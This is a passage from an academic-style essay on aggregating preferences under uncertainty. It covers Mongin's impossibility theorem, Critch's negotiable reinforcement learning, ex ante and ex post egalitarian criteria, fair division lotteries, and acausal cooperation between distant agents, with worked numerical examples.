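Mongin applies the argument against spurious unanimity even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the destruction and regrets the comfort, while the other feels the reverse, and each thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets. Mongin denies that their agreement should bind an observer. His argument is less persuasive here, because neither group has made a mistake that the other could correct, and both will get what they want on balance. People who trade with one another also agree for opposite reasons, and we don't normally think worse of the trade. The argument is strongest when the agreement depends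 on a factual disagreement in which events will prove one side wrong.

### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem fails once beliefs differ. Mongin proved this in 1995 using Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which probabilities come from a person's preferences instead of being given in advance. Suppose that A, B and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the group respects Pareto indifference and strict Pareto, and that A and B rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Then if A and B have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities. When they differ in both, as people usually do, no such group ranking exists.

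In the bet, A gives the first state a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. The Pareto principle requires the group's value for a prospect to be a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Consider a benefit that goes only to A and is equally good in both states. A values it 1.5 times as much in the first state as in the second, and since nobody else is affected, the group must do the same. If the group has its own probabilities, it must therefore give the first state a probability of 0.6. The same reasoning about a benefit to B requires a probability of 0.4, so the group cannot meet both requirements.

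If A and B have the same utility function, no outcome can benefit only one of them, so the contradiction disappears and the group can average their probabilities. The group could also avoid the contradiction by giving one person no weight, but that violates strict Pareto.

Weakening Savage's axioms does not help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if the group satisfies only statewise dominance rather than the sure-thing principle. The group could also value the same outcome differently in different states, so that a benefit to A may count for more when it rains. But then we can't use the group's choices to separate how likely it thinks rain is from how much it cares about what happens in the rain.

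Many welfare economists therefore drop ex ante Pareto and keep only ex post Pareto. Their usual reason is that people have authority over their own values but not over the facts. An observer has to take A's utilities as given, but can dispute A's forecast with evidence. This seems right, though Mongin complains that it leaves open which probabilities the group should use.

Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse also point out that an outcome in one description is still a risky prospect in a more detailed one. If the outcome is "the bridge opens", for example, people can disagree about what that will lead to, and then about what will follow from that. An observer who keeps refining the description may keep reversing which of two options they prefer. In practice we stop refining somewhere, but people's unanimous judgments about the outcomes at that point may still depend on their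 forecasts of what happens next.

### Agreement on shared probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). A group would have to respect unanimous preferences only between prospects that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This excludes the bet, because A and B disagree about how likely each state is. If they agreed that a coin was fair, the group would still have to respect their shared preferences between prospects that depend only on the coin.

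With this restriction, the impossibility disappears. The group's utility for final outcomes is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for any event is a weighted average of individual probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, so the group might give more weight to a better forecaster's beliefs without giving more weight to that person's welfare.

Mongin and Pivato show that agreement can still mislead when people have private information. Suppose there are three possible states, and A and B start with the same probabilities for them. A then learns that the third state is not the actual one, and B learns that the first is not. Neither knows what the other has learned.

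| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting probability | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| A, knowing that the third state is false | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B, knowing that the first state is false | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average of the two | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Each person's utility from option G | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each person's utility from option H | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A and B both expect 96 from G and 4 from H. They also agree on how likely each option is to pay 100, so the restricted principle applies and the group must choose G. But anyone who combines their information can see that only the second state is possible, so H will certainly give both people 100 and G will give them nothing. Averaging their probabilities still favors G, because the average gives the true state a probability of only 0.04.

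In this case A and B have the same utilities and agree about every probability that matters to the choice, but the observer can learn more from their beliefs than either of them knows. Mongin has a similar example in which two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn that contains very few white balls. Anyone who draws a white ball will think that probably only one of the two balls is white. If both people report this, an observer who knows how the draws work can infer that both balls are white. If the two people heard each other's reports, they would infer it too and change their minds.

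So the counterexample mainly supports sharing information before counting anybody's preference. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, their revised probabilities must be equal once these are common knowledge. After enough discussion, A and B would either agree for good reasons or stop agreeing. The restriction Gilboa and colleagues proposed remains useful for people who share all their evidence but still disagree because they started from different assumptions.

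### A machine with two principals

Suppose that A and B are building a machine to act for both of them, and each will judge the design by their own beliefs. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what policy the machine must follow if no other policy is to be better for one of them without being worse for the other. In its later decisions, the machine must give more weight to the utility of whoever better predicted what it observes, rather than keep the weights fixed.

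The reason is a short calculation. Before the machine starts, a Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of what A and B expect from it. Let w_A and w_B be the weights, and let P_A(h) and P_B(h) be the probabilities that A and B gave in advance to a series of observations h. After observing h, the machine can still affect only the part of the sum that concerns h. It should therefore maximize

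w_A P_A(h) E_A[U_A | h] + w_B P_B(h) E_B[U_B | h],

where E_A[U_A | h] is the utility that A would expect after observing h, and the B term is similar. So the machine multiplies each person's original weight by the probability they gave to what happened.

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and A gave rain a probability of 0.6 while B gave it 0.4. If it rains, multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B. Dividing by their sum of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If it stays dry, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. If both treat each day's weather as independent of the last, ten rainy days in a row leave B with a weight of less than 0.02.

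A and B accept this because each expects to gain. Suppose the machine has one unit of a resource to divide after the first day, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives about 69 per cent to the person who predicted better. Each expects, given their own beliefs, a utility of about 0.721, compared with 0.707 from an equal split. The policy is a bet on the weather, and it avoids Mongin's theorem only because the machine does not evaluate plans with a single set of probabilities.

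The agreement is therefore spurious in Mongin's sense. If the real chance of rain is one half, each person's expected utility from the bet is about 0.693, and both would do better with an equal split. The machine also gives more weight to the welfare of whoever predicts better. It is sensible to trust A's forecasts more after ten rainy days, but A's success is no reason for A's welfare to matter fifty times as much as B's. A machine with fixed weights could update its forecasts from the weather without changing how much each person's welfare counts.

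Critch's result is more convincing as an account of what people with different beliefs would agree to build. A and B must each decide whether to share a machine or go their own way, and each has only their own beliefs to go on. Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell (2018) developed the framework further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and studied how a simple agent of this kind behaves. If A and B wanted the bet and the resource was theirs to divide, B's consent gives the machine a reason to honour the bet after the rain. The fact that both expected to gain is, on its own, a weaker reason, because by then B's forecast looks worse and an equal split is still available.

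## Criteria that count both chances and outcomes

Many people who prefer Diamond's coin to the outright prospect would prefer even more to give A and B ½ each for certain. Ex post egalitarians cannot explain the preference for the coin over the outright prospect, and ex ante egalitarians cannot explain the preference for certain equality over the coin. Several economists have looked for a criterion that supports both preferences.

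### The lowest of several weighted averages

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, proposed a rule that evaluates a prospect using several sets of weights. Each set gives a non-negative weight to each person in each state, and the weights in a set sum to 1. For each set, the rule multiplies every utility by its weight and adds up the results. The lowest total is the prospect's score.

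The rule was designed for incomes, but Mongin and Pivato apply it to utilities, with four weightings.

| Weighting | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails | Equal split | Coin | Outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
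| Lowest | | | | | **0.5** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The coin gives 1 to A on heads and 1 to B on tails, so under weighting 1 it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The outright prospect gives 1 to A in both states, so under weighting 3 it scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The shared toss gives both people 1 on heads and nothing on tails. It scores 0.5, the same as the equal split, because the weights on each state sum to 0.5 under every weighting.

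Each weighting gives one person a total weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The outright prospect scores lowest when B, who gets nothing, has the weight of 0.7. With the coin, a different person gets nothing in each state, so the coin's lowest score is higher.

This depends on the choice of weightings. Suppose we add a weighting that gives A 0.1 on heads and 0.4 on tails, and B 0.4 on heads and 0.1 on tails. The coin's score then falls to 0.2, below the outright prospect's 0.3. Ben-Porath and colleagues' rule therefore allows Diamond's preference but does not require it. Mongin and Pivato complain that it is unclear how to choose from such a large family, and that the weights need an interpretation.

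### Averaging an ex ante and an ex post score

A more transparent method is to score the prospect once ex ante and once ex post, and then average the two scores. If λ is the weight on chances, between 0 and 1, the final score is

V = λ × (ex ante score) + (1 − λ) × (ex post score).

For both scores, we can weight the lower figure by ¾ and the higher one by ¼. These rank-based weights come from the Gini index of inequality. The table shows the scores when λ is ½.

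| Prospect | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Outright | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any λ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking. Ben-Porath and colleagues had this kind of average in mind, and their family of rules includes it.

Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, argue that a reasonable criterion has to lie between the ex ante and ex post scores. Under their central axiom, one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for each person beforehand and in each state afterwards, and strictly better in at least one of these comparisons.

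1. Compare the coin with ½ each for certain. Both people's prospects are equally good, but each of the coin's outcomes is only as good as ¼ each. So ½ each is better than the coin.
2. Compare the coin with ¼ each for certain. The outcomes are now equally good in both states, but each person expects ½ from the coin. So the coin is better than ¼ each.
3. The outright prospect involves no risk and is exactly as good as ¼ each. So the coin is better than the outright prospect.

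The general theorem also requires a complete and continuous ranking that favours higher incomes and does not change if we multiply every income by the same number. A further axiom applies when each income is a personal factor multiplied by a factor that depends on the state. Improving the second factor must improve the prospect, whatever the personal factors are. Gajdos and Maurin prove that the final score must then lie strictly between the ex ante and ex post scores whenever these differ. The weight λ can vary between prospects unless we add more axioms, one of which treats the two scores symmetrically and fixes λ at ½.

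The argument assumes that the group judges a risk everyone shares by its average. Gajdos and Maurin make no assumptions about individuals' preferences, so the group may be more cautious than the average implies. If the group dislikes uncertainty more than inequality, the outright prospect ranks first under their axioms, the coin second and the shared toss last. The coin always ranks between the other two unless all three are equally good.

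One of their policy examples shows how much can depend on λ. A country has two sectors of equal size, and everyone earns $1,000 a month. If the government allows international trade, wages in the first sector will stay the same, while wages in the second will rise to $1,500 or fall to $600, depending on foreign demand. If these outcomes are equally likely, workers in the second sector expect $1,050, and trade has an ex ante score of ¾ × 1,000 + ¼ × 1,050 = 1,012.5. Its ex post score is 1,125 if demand is high and 700 if it is low, an average of 912.5. Without trade, both scores are 1,000. The government should therefore allow trade only if λ is above 0.875, and the axioms do not determine whether λ should be that high.

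*An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* combines the two concerns differently. It takes a Gini measure of people's average results and adds a quadratic term for how their results are correlated, so it can favour people winning or losing together over one person winning at another's expense.

### Two defects at once

Fleurbaey objects that an average of this kind can violate both statewise dominance, as ex ante criteria do, and ex ante Pareto, as ex post criteria do. We can test this on Diamond's example by giving the winner of the toss w instead of 1. With λ at ½, the toss then scores 0.375w.

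- The outright prospect scores 0.25, so the group prefers the toss if w is above ⅔. When w is between ⅔ and 1, the toss has the worse outcome on both heads and tails.
- The equal split scores 0.5, so the group refuses the toss if w is below 4⁄3. When w is between 1 and 4⁄3, both people expect more than ½ from the toss and would prefer it.

Fleurbaey is therefore right about the example. A larger λ makes the first range larger and the second smaller, but both remain as long as λ is strictly between 0 and 1. Mongin and Pivato's four weightings lead to the same two violations, for w between 0.75 and 1 and between 1 and 1.25. Averaging does not help Machina's mother either, because once Abby has won, another toss scores 0.375 and handing over the treat scores only 0.25.

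The problem does not depend on averaging. Any continuous criterion that ranks the equal split strictly above the coin will still do so if we raise the winner's prize slightly. This violates ex ante Pareto, because the coin then gives everyone a higher expected utility. Preferring the coin to the outright prospect conflicts with statewise dominance if the group is impartial. Anyone with both preferences must accept both violations or deny that the utilities are complete.

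### When what might have happened counts

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber's *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* explores the possibility that the utilities are incomplete. In their model, how well B fares on heads can depend on what B would have had on tails. Dominance then compares situations that include what would have happened otherwise, so losing a fair toss can be better than losing without one. They also require that people who face no risk and are unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. This requirement and their other axioms leave two families of criteria.

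Criteria in the first family add up one term for each person in each state. Each term depends only on that person's own utility, including what they would have had in the other states. Suppose the group also ranks prospects by its members' expected utility whenever they would all be equally well off in each state. Each person's terms must then add up to a function of their expected utility. Since the terms do not depend on how anyone else fares, this also holds when some people would be better off than others. The group therefore ranks all prospects by a sum of functions of expected utilities. This is ex ante prioritarianism again, which does not prefer the equal split to the coin flip.

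The second family escapes this result. One version blends each person's final and expected utility in equal parts. If y_A and y_B are the blended figures in a given state, the state's value for two people is

√[(1 + y_A)(1 + y_B)],

and the group averages these values over the states. When the coin lands heads, A's blended figure is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, so the value is √(1.75 × 1.25), or about 1.48. It is the same on tails. The outright prospect is worth √(2 × 1), about 1.41, while the equal split and the shared toss are both worth 1.5. This criterion therefore supports both preferences and also accepts good risks that everyone shares.

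Its drawback appears when only some people take a risk. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 4.02 and 0.02, which has an expected value of 2.02. If Bob has the same choice and would get the same outcome as Ann, the group lets them gamble. If only Ann would be gambling, the group refuses. The refusal does not depend on how much Bob has, whereas it could under Fleurbaey's criterion. Still, the group is more cautious than Ann about a risk that only she faces.

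The formula also fails if a blended figure is −1 or lower, and it still violates ex ante Pareto. If the winner of the toss got 1.04, each person would expect 0.52, but the group would still choose the equal split.

### Life-or-death prospects

The conflict between ex ante and ex post aims is milder when each person has only two possible outcomes. In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) studied prospects in which people either live or die, beginning with two people whose risks are independent. They found more ways to respect both kinds of aims together than when utilities can take any value.

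A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let p and q be two people's chances of survival. As in the earlier case of the hazard, suppose an outcome is worth 1 if both live, 0.25 if one lives and 0 if neither does. If the risks are independent, the expected value is

pq + 0.25[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = 0.25(p + q) + 0.5pq.

This criterion is ex post, but if living has a utility of 1 and dying 0, p and q are also the two people's expected utilities. The formula's value increases with each of them, so the group respects ex ante Pareto. For a given total, the value is highest when the chances are equal. Chances of 50 per cent each give 0.375, while chances of 80 and 20 per cent give 0.33. So the group can prefer equal chances merely because it dislikes unequal outcomes.

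This works because a person's expected utility determines how likely they are to live. With more than two possible utilities, an expected utility of ½ could mean a utility of ½ for certain or an even chance of 0 or 1, and the group has to treat these cases differently if it cares about outcomes.

A prospect's score also depends on whether people's chances are independent. Diamond's coin toss ensures that exactly one person wins, so it scores no higher than the outright prospect. Two separate tosses would score higher but would sometimes require a second good. *Evaluating life or death prospects* extends the analysis to dependent risks and larger groups, and addresses how best to allocate reductions in risk.

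### Lotteries over nearly fair divisions

Researchers who study how to divide goods often avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. They call a division *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. *Fairness under Uncertainty* (Gajdos and Tallon 2002) points out that if nobody will envy anyone in any state, nobody can envy anyone's prospects beforehand. But ruling out later envy can prevent people from sharing risk efficiently.

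Suppose two people will divide a harvest that is equally likely to be 2 or 8 units, and one is more cautious than the other. Only equal shares avoid envy in both cases, so each person would get 1 or 4 units. If the cautious person's utility is the logarithm of what they get and the other's is the square root, both would have higher expected utility if the cautious person got 0.1 units more of the small harvest and 0.3 less of the large one. But one of them would then envy the other whichever harvest came. Gajdos and Tallon suggest giving everyone an equal claim to the harvest in each state and letting them trade, so that any remaining envy comes from trades they chose to make.

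With indivisible goods, some envy may be unavoidable even without risk. A weaker standard is *envy-freeness up to one good*, under which anyone who envies another person would stop if we removed a single good from that person's share. Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish proved in *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) that a lottery can select only divisions that meet this standard, while also ensuring beforehand that nobody expects more, by their own values, from another person's share than from their own. The result holds for any number of people, provided each person values a set of goods at the sum of their values for the separate goods.

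For two people, it is enough to toss a coin to decide who picks first, then have them take turns choosing their favourite remaining good. The first picker does not envy the second, because they value each of their own picks at least as much as the other person's next one. The second picker would not envy the first if the first good taken were removed. Before the toss, the worst case for either person is that both want the same goods in the same order. Going first then gets them their first, third and fifth favourites and so on, and going second gets them the rest, so on average each person receives at least half the total value as they judge it.

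If two people take turns picking from four goods worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 to both, the first picker gets 10 and the second gets 5. Each expects 7.5 before a coin toss decides who picks first. Tossing a coin for all four goods would give them the same expectation, but the loser would have nothing and would still envy the winner after we removed any one good. Diamond's example has only one good, so giving it to either person passes the test of removing one good, because nothing is left to envy. The coin toss is then needed only to meet the requirement about expectations.

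## Acausal partners who end up with nothing

In Diamond's example, one government chooses for both A and B and can toss a coin for them. Acausal partners have to reach a compromise without being able to contact or affect one another. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter that shows how they might do it. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer without consulting the others. Answering "cooperate" gives every other person $2, and answering "defect" gives $5 to the person who answers. Each does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but they get only $5 each if all defect and $38 each if all cooperate. Hofstadter thought that people who know they reason alike should cooperate, since each can expect the rest to reach the same conclusion. Causal decision theorists disagree, because one person's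 answer doesn't change anyone else's.

Oesterheld extends the argument to agents in parts of the universe too far apart to have any contact. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She could reduce it by 1 more unit, or use the same effort to create art and science that distant agents value at 100. One of those agents may live where there are many fascinating things but also a great deal of suffering. If the two reason alike, each can serve the other's goal and expect the other to do the same.

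In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein distinguishes this kind of cooperation, which relies on the parties reasoning similarly, from acausal trade by mutual simulation. He thinks only superhuman AI systems could manage the latter, but he sees no difference in principle between the two.

### Why partners would maximize the same sum

The partners need a common standard for choosing what to do. Oesterheld assumes that this standard satisfies expected utility theory and ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every partner does. A version of Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the partners must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. This version uses a weaker Pareto condition than Harsanyi's, so some weights can be zero.

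Treutlein proves that partners who use different weights generally miss gains they could all have shared. In one of his examples, Alice controls 10 units of a resource and Bob controls 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal gives her a utility of 1. When either partner spends x units on Bob's goal, Bob gets √(2x), and his utilities from the two partners' spending add up. If each partner spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11.3 and he gets 3.85. They should spend equal amounts on Bob's goal, because otherwise the last unit from one partner would do more for him than the last unit from the other. This plan maximizes Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's.

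The proof assumes that each partner's contribution adds to the others'. Each can then maximize the sum locally without knowing exactly what the others are doing. The assumption fails for someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and has no use for a second one.

### Weights that leave somebody out

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can leave a partner with nothing. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own strawberry and vanilla cakes. They cannot communicate, but each can send cake to the others.

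| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Owns | Utility without trade | Utility after a good swap | Utility with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone gains from the good swap, in which player 1 ends up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. But with equal weights on these scales, player 2 gets all the strawberry cake and player 1 gets all the vanilla, so player 3 loses even the cake they had.

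Changing the weights usually just changes who gets nothing. If player 3's utility counts three times as much, player 3 gets all the vanilla and player 1 gets none. With a weight of exactly two, a vanilla cake adds the same amount to the sum whether player 1 or player 3 eats it. A division of the vanilla that benefits both of them then maximizes the sum, but so does one that gives player 3 none. Diamond's good raises the same problem, because a fair toss can have the same weighted sum as both outright gifts but never a higher one than both.

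Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give every partner the same expected gain from the compromise. He acknowledges that such weights do not always exist, and that someone still has to decide how to compare gains. He rejects the easier method of scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them up. Under that method, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar might spend half her fortune on the beggar's goals and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join.

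Treutlein makes the same objection to scaling utilities by their variance, which Oesterheld had thought promising. In his counterexample, both players get 0 if each does what is best for themselves. Maximizing the scaled sum instead requires player 1 to lose 1 so that player 2 can gain 3, although player 2 can do nothing for player 1 in return. Treutlein therefore prefers to select a compromise directly and work out the weights afterwards. He favours maximizing Nash's product of gains.

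This protects partners against losing from the deal in expectation, but it may offer little to someone who has nothing to contribute. Treutlein thinks it unfair for a partner to contribute very little and gain a lot, and notes that the others could form a smaller group without them. Oesterheld also suggests that gains should reflect the resources each partner invests, but he argues that we should help partners who cannot help us, because our decision to do so may correlate with the decisions of agents who can help us even though we cannot help them. This dispute doesn't arise in Diamond's example, since A and B contribute nothing and have equal claims.

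### A deal that favours whoever is lucky

Weights that look fair when the partners choose them can later leave one partner with nothing. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will share the output of a distant cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. On the first day, neither knows which flavour the machine makes. On the second day they find out, and each presses one of two buttons. One button gives the agent who presses it some cake, and the other gives their partner 20 per cent more than that amount.

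Suppose the flavours are equally likely and the smaller amount is one cake. The table shows agent 1's utility. Agent 2's is the same with the flavours reversed.

| Policy | Strawberry machine | Vanilla machine | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps the cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

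On the first day, the agents are in symmetrical positions. The last policy maximises the unweighted sum of their utilities, and both agents prefer it. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 has to send away cake and gets nothing back. Had the agents waited until the second day to choose weights, they might reasonably have counted agent 1's utility twice, which would have led each to send cake to the other. Oesterheld thinks they should commit to the first-day weights, even though one agent is then certain to lose.

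### Partners who may never exist

In the cake example, both agents exist on the first day. Stuart Armstrong considers partners who may never exist in his 2017 series of posts, *Acausal trade*. In one post, he sets out two models, "waiting souls" and "existing souls".

The waiting souls negotiate before the universe begins, when nobody knows who will exist. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that A and B will exist, and q_AB the probability that both will. If the souls gave each utility the same weight, a partner's weight would stay the same as the chance that they exist shrank, and would then drop suddenly to nothing when the chance reached zero. To avoid this jump, the weights should depend on the probabilities. The simplest way is to maximize

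q_A U_A + q_B U_B.

In the other model, a partner's utility counts only if that partner exists at some point. Let I_A be 1 if A exists and 0 otherwise, and define I_B in the same way. The partners now maximize the expected value of

I_A U_A + I_B U_B.

To compare the models, suppose that each agent gives up little of its own utility when it starts helping the other, but more with each further step. Once A has raised U_B by x, each further unit costs A x units of its own utility. Under the waiting souls' agreement, A should continue until q_A x equals q_B. Under the existing souls' agreement, A knows that A exists and thinks that B exists with probability q_AB/q_A, so A should stop when x equals q_AB/q_A. Armstrong also considers multiplying each agent's term in the existing souls' formula by that agent's probability of existing, which favours the agents most likely to exist.

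The last two columns give the amounts when A has a 0.6 chance of existing and B has a 0.3 chance.

| Agreement | A raises U_B by | B raises U_A by | If existence is independent | If A and B cannot both exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls | q_B/q_A | q_A/q_B | 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Existing souls | q_AB/q_A | q_AB/q_B | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 |
| Existing souls, weighted by probability | q_B q_AB/q_A² | q_A q_AB/q_B² | 0.15 and 1.2 | 0 and 0 |

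A partner who never exists can therefore still have a claim under the waiting souls' agreement. If A exists and B does not, A must pursue B's goal as much as if B existed. By contrast, existing souls owe B nothing once they know that B does not exist, though they may do something for B's goal while they are unsure.

Uncertainty about whether a partner exists reduces trade even between agents who do exist. Suppose that A and B exist independently, each with probability q. If either exists, it raises the other's utility by q and gives up q²/2 of its own, and there is a probability q that the other exists and does the same. Its expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2, so halving q from 1 to ½ reduces the gain from ½ to ⅛. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because partners are less likely to exist and also do less for each other. Treutlein finds roughly the same pattern when utility grows with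 the square root of resources, but a slower decline when it grows with their logarithm.

Waiting souls who each have the same chance q of existing always raise each other's utility by 1, and each loses ½ by doing so. Before anyone exists, each can expect a gain of q − q/2 = q/2, which shrinks in proportion to q but stays positive. But if A already exists and q is 0.3, A loses ½ for certain and expects only 0.3 from B in return. If A and B cannot both exist, A loses ½ and gets nothing.

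### Insurance that comes too late

Armstrong thinks existing agents have no reason to honour the waiting souls' agreement. In another 2017 post in the *Acausal trade* series, he compares the agreement to insurance against never having existed, which only people who already exist could buy. If a powerful being told you that you'd had an even chance of being born with radically different values, ones you consider stupid, you would gain nothing by pursuing those values now.

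He compares this to a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you a much larger sum, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. If you think about this before the toss, you can expect to gain by becoming the sort of agent who hands over the money. If you first hear of the puzzle when the predictor tells you that the coin landed tails, you can only lose by paying. Agents can often prepare for such cases in advance, but not before they exist.

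Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent who might be a simulation, run before the real agent exists, could benefit from agreeing, and so could an agent surrounded by others who enforce the agreement. And if worlds in which A never exists are as real as A's own, and A cares about what happens in them, A can trade with their agents in the ordinary acausal way.

### Four ways of ending up with nothing

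Neither Oesterheld nor Armstrong discusses Diamond's example, but we can apply the rival criteria of fairness to their examples. Whether it is fair for a partner to get nothing depends on the reason.

Agent 1 gets nothing from a vanilla machine through bad luck. She exists, and the same policy would have given her 4.4 if the machine had made strawberry. This is like losing Diamond's coin toss, so his objection doesn't apply. An ex post egalitarian can still object, because the agents could have sent cake to each other. The equally distributed equivalent, calculated with square roots, is 1.1 if one agent gets everything and about 1.75 if they exchange. The ex post egalitarian therefore prefers the exchange, although both agents expected more from the policy that gives one of them everything.

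Because of the weights, the sum gives player 3 no cake in any possible state. Diamond's objection applies if player 3's claim is as strong as the others'. The injustice is arguably worse than in his original example, where the utilitarian is at least willing to toss the coin. A player who foresaw the result would refuse to join, so the case mostly arises when somebody commits to the weights before working out what they imply.

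It is harder to say who has a complaint when B gets nothing because B does not exist in any realized world. Diamond had in mind two people who both want something and have equal claims to it. On Broome's theory, unfairness also consists in failing to satisfy somebody's claim, and here nobody exists to have one. Even if the waiting souls would have insisted on a share for B, they are an invention, like the people in Harsanyi's lottery of life who have not yet received their genes. I don't think we can wrong someone who never exists by keeping resources they would have wanted.

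In the remaining case, B gets nothing in one realized world but gains in another. If B's goals concern both worlds, we should look at B's total, which is more than nothing. This assumes B is a single agent, or at least a single set of goals. If the B in each world is a separate person who cares only about life there, one of them does get nothing, and the other's gain doesn't compensate them.

### Four policies for two worlds

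To see how the criteria handle these cases, suppose two worlds are equally likely and only one will be actual. The actual world will contain one unit of a resource, and each partner's utility equals the amount that goes to their goals. The partners, A and B, can give the whole unit to A in both worlds, give it to A in one world and B in the other, or divide it equally. They can also divide it by a method that wastes a tenth of it.

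| Policy | First world (A, B) | Second world (A, B) | Equal-weight sum | Square roots of expected utilities | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One world each | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Half each | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 each after waste | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

Utilitarian partners would give everything to A rather than waste a tenth. Ex ante and ex post egalitarians would both accept the waste to avoid giving everything to A, but they disagree about the policy of giving each partner one world. Ex ante egalitarians rank this policy above the wasteful division because each partner expects ½ instead of 0.45. Ex post egalitarians rank it below because one partner is certain to get nothing. If that partner is B, ex ante egalitarians will say that B had a fair chance, while ex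 post egalitarians will say that the chance did not justify such an unequal result.

If both worlds are real and the partners care about the total across them, the disagreement disappears. A and B each get a total of 1 whether they take one world each or half of each world. The equally distributed equivalent is 1 for both policies, 0.9 for the wasteful division, and 0.5 for giving everything to A, which leaves A with 2 and B with nothing. There is no longer any risk, so the partners don't have to choose between equal chances and equal results.

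Even with many real worlds, risk can remain if the same unknown fact affects all of them. If an independent coin toss in each of a thousand worlds decides whose goal gets the unit, B's share will almost certainly be close to half. But if one fact about physics decides this in every world, B gets either all the units or none, which is as risky as a single toss. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ecl potential objections and faq* makes this point about risk aversion in general. It mentions the moral weight of similar beings and the difficulty of AI alignment as facts that may be correlated across worlds, and recommends averaging separately for each possible state of such a fact before combining the results. An ex post egalitarian could likewise measure inequality separately for each state.

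### Whether the loser had a fair chance

We can say that the partners treated agent 1 fairly only if she had a chance at the cake. But nobody tossed a coin, and the machine made vanilla all along, so "half a chance" only describes the agents' uncertainty. The same is true of most acausal bargains, which concern facts about distant places that nobody chose at random.

Ignorance can partly substitute for a lottery, because if neither agent knows whom the rule will favour, neither can choose it out of favouritism. This requires that neither could easily have found out. In an example of Armstrong's, the predictor's decision depends on whether 17 × 19 = 323 instead of on a coin. You may be unsure at first, but the sensible thing is to do the multiplication, not to make commitments based on your uncertainty. A deal that gave everything to A if 17 × 19 = 323 would be a poor substitute for a lottery,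 even if B had been slow to work out the product. Ignorance also does not guarantee that the criterion is acceptable, as the case of the official who acts on an unknown prejudice shows.

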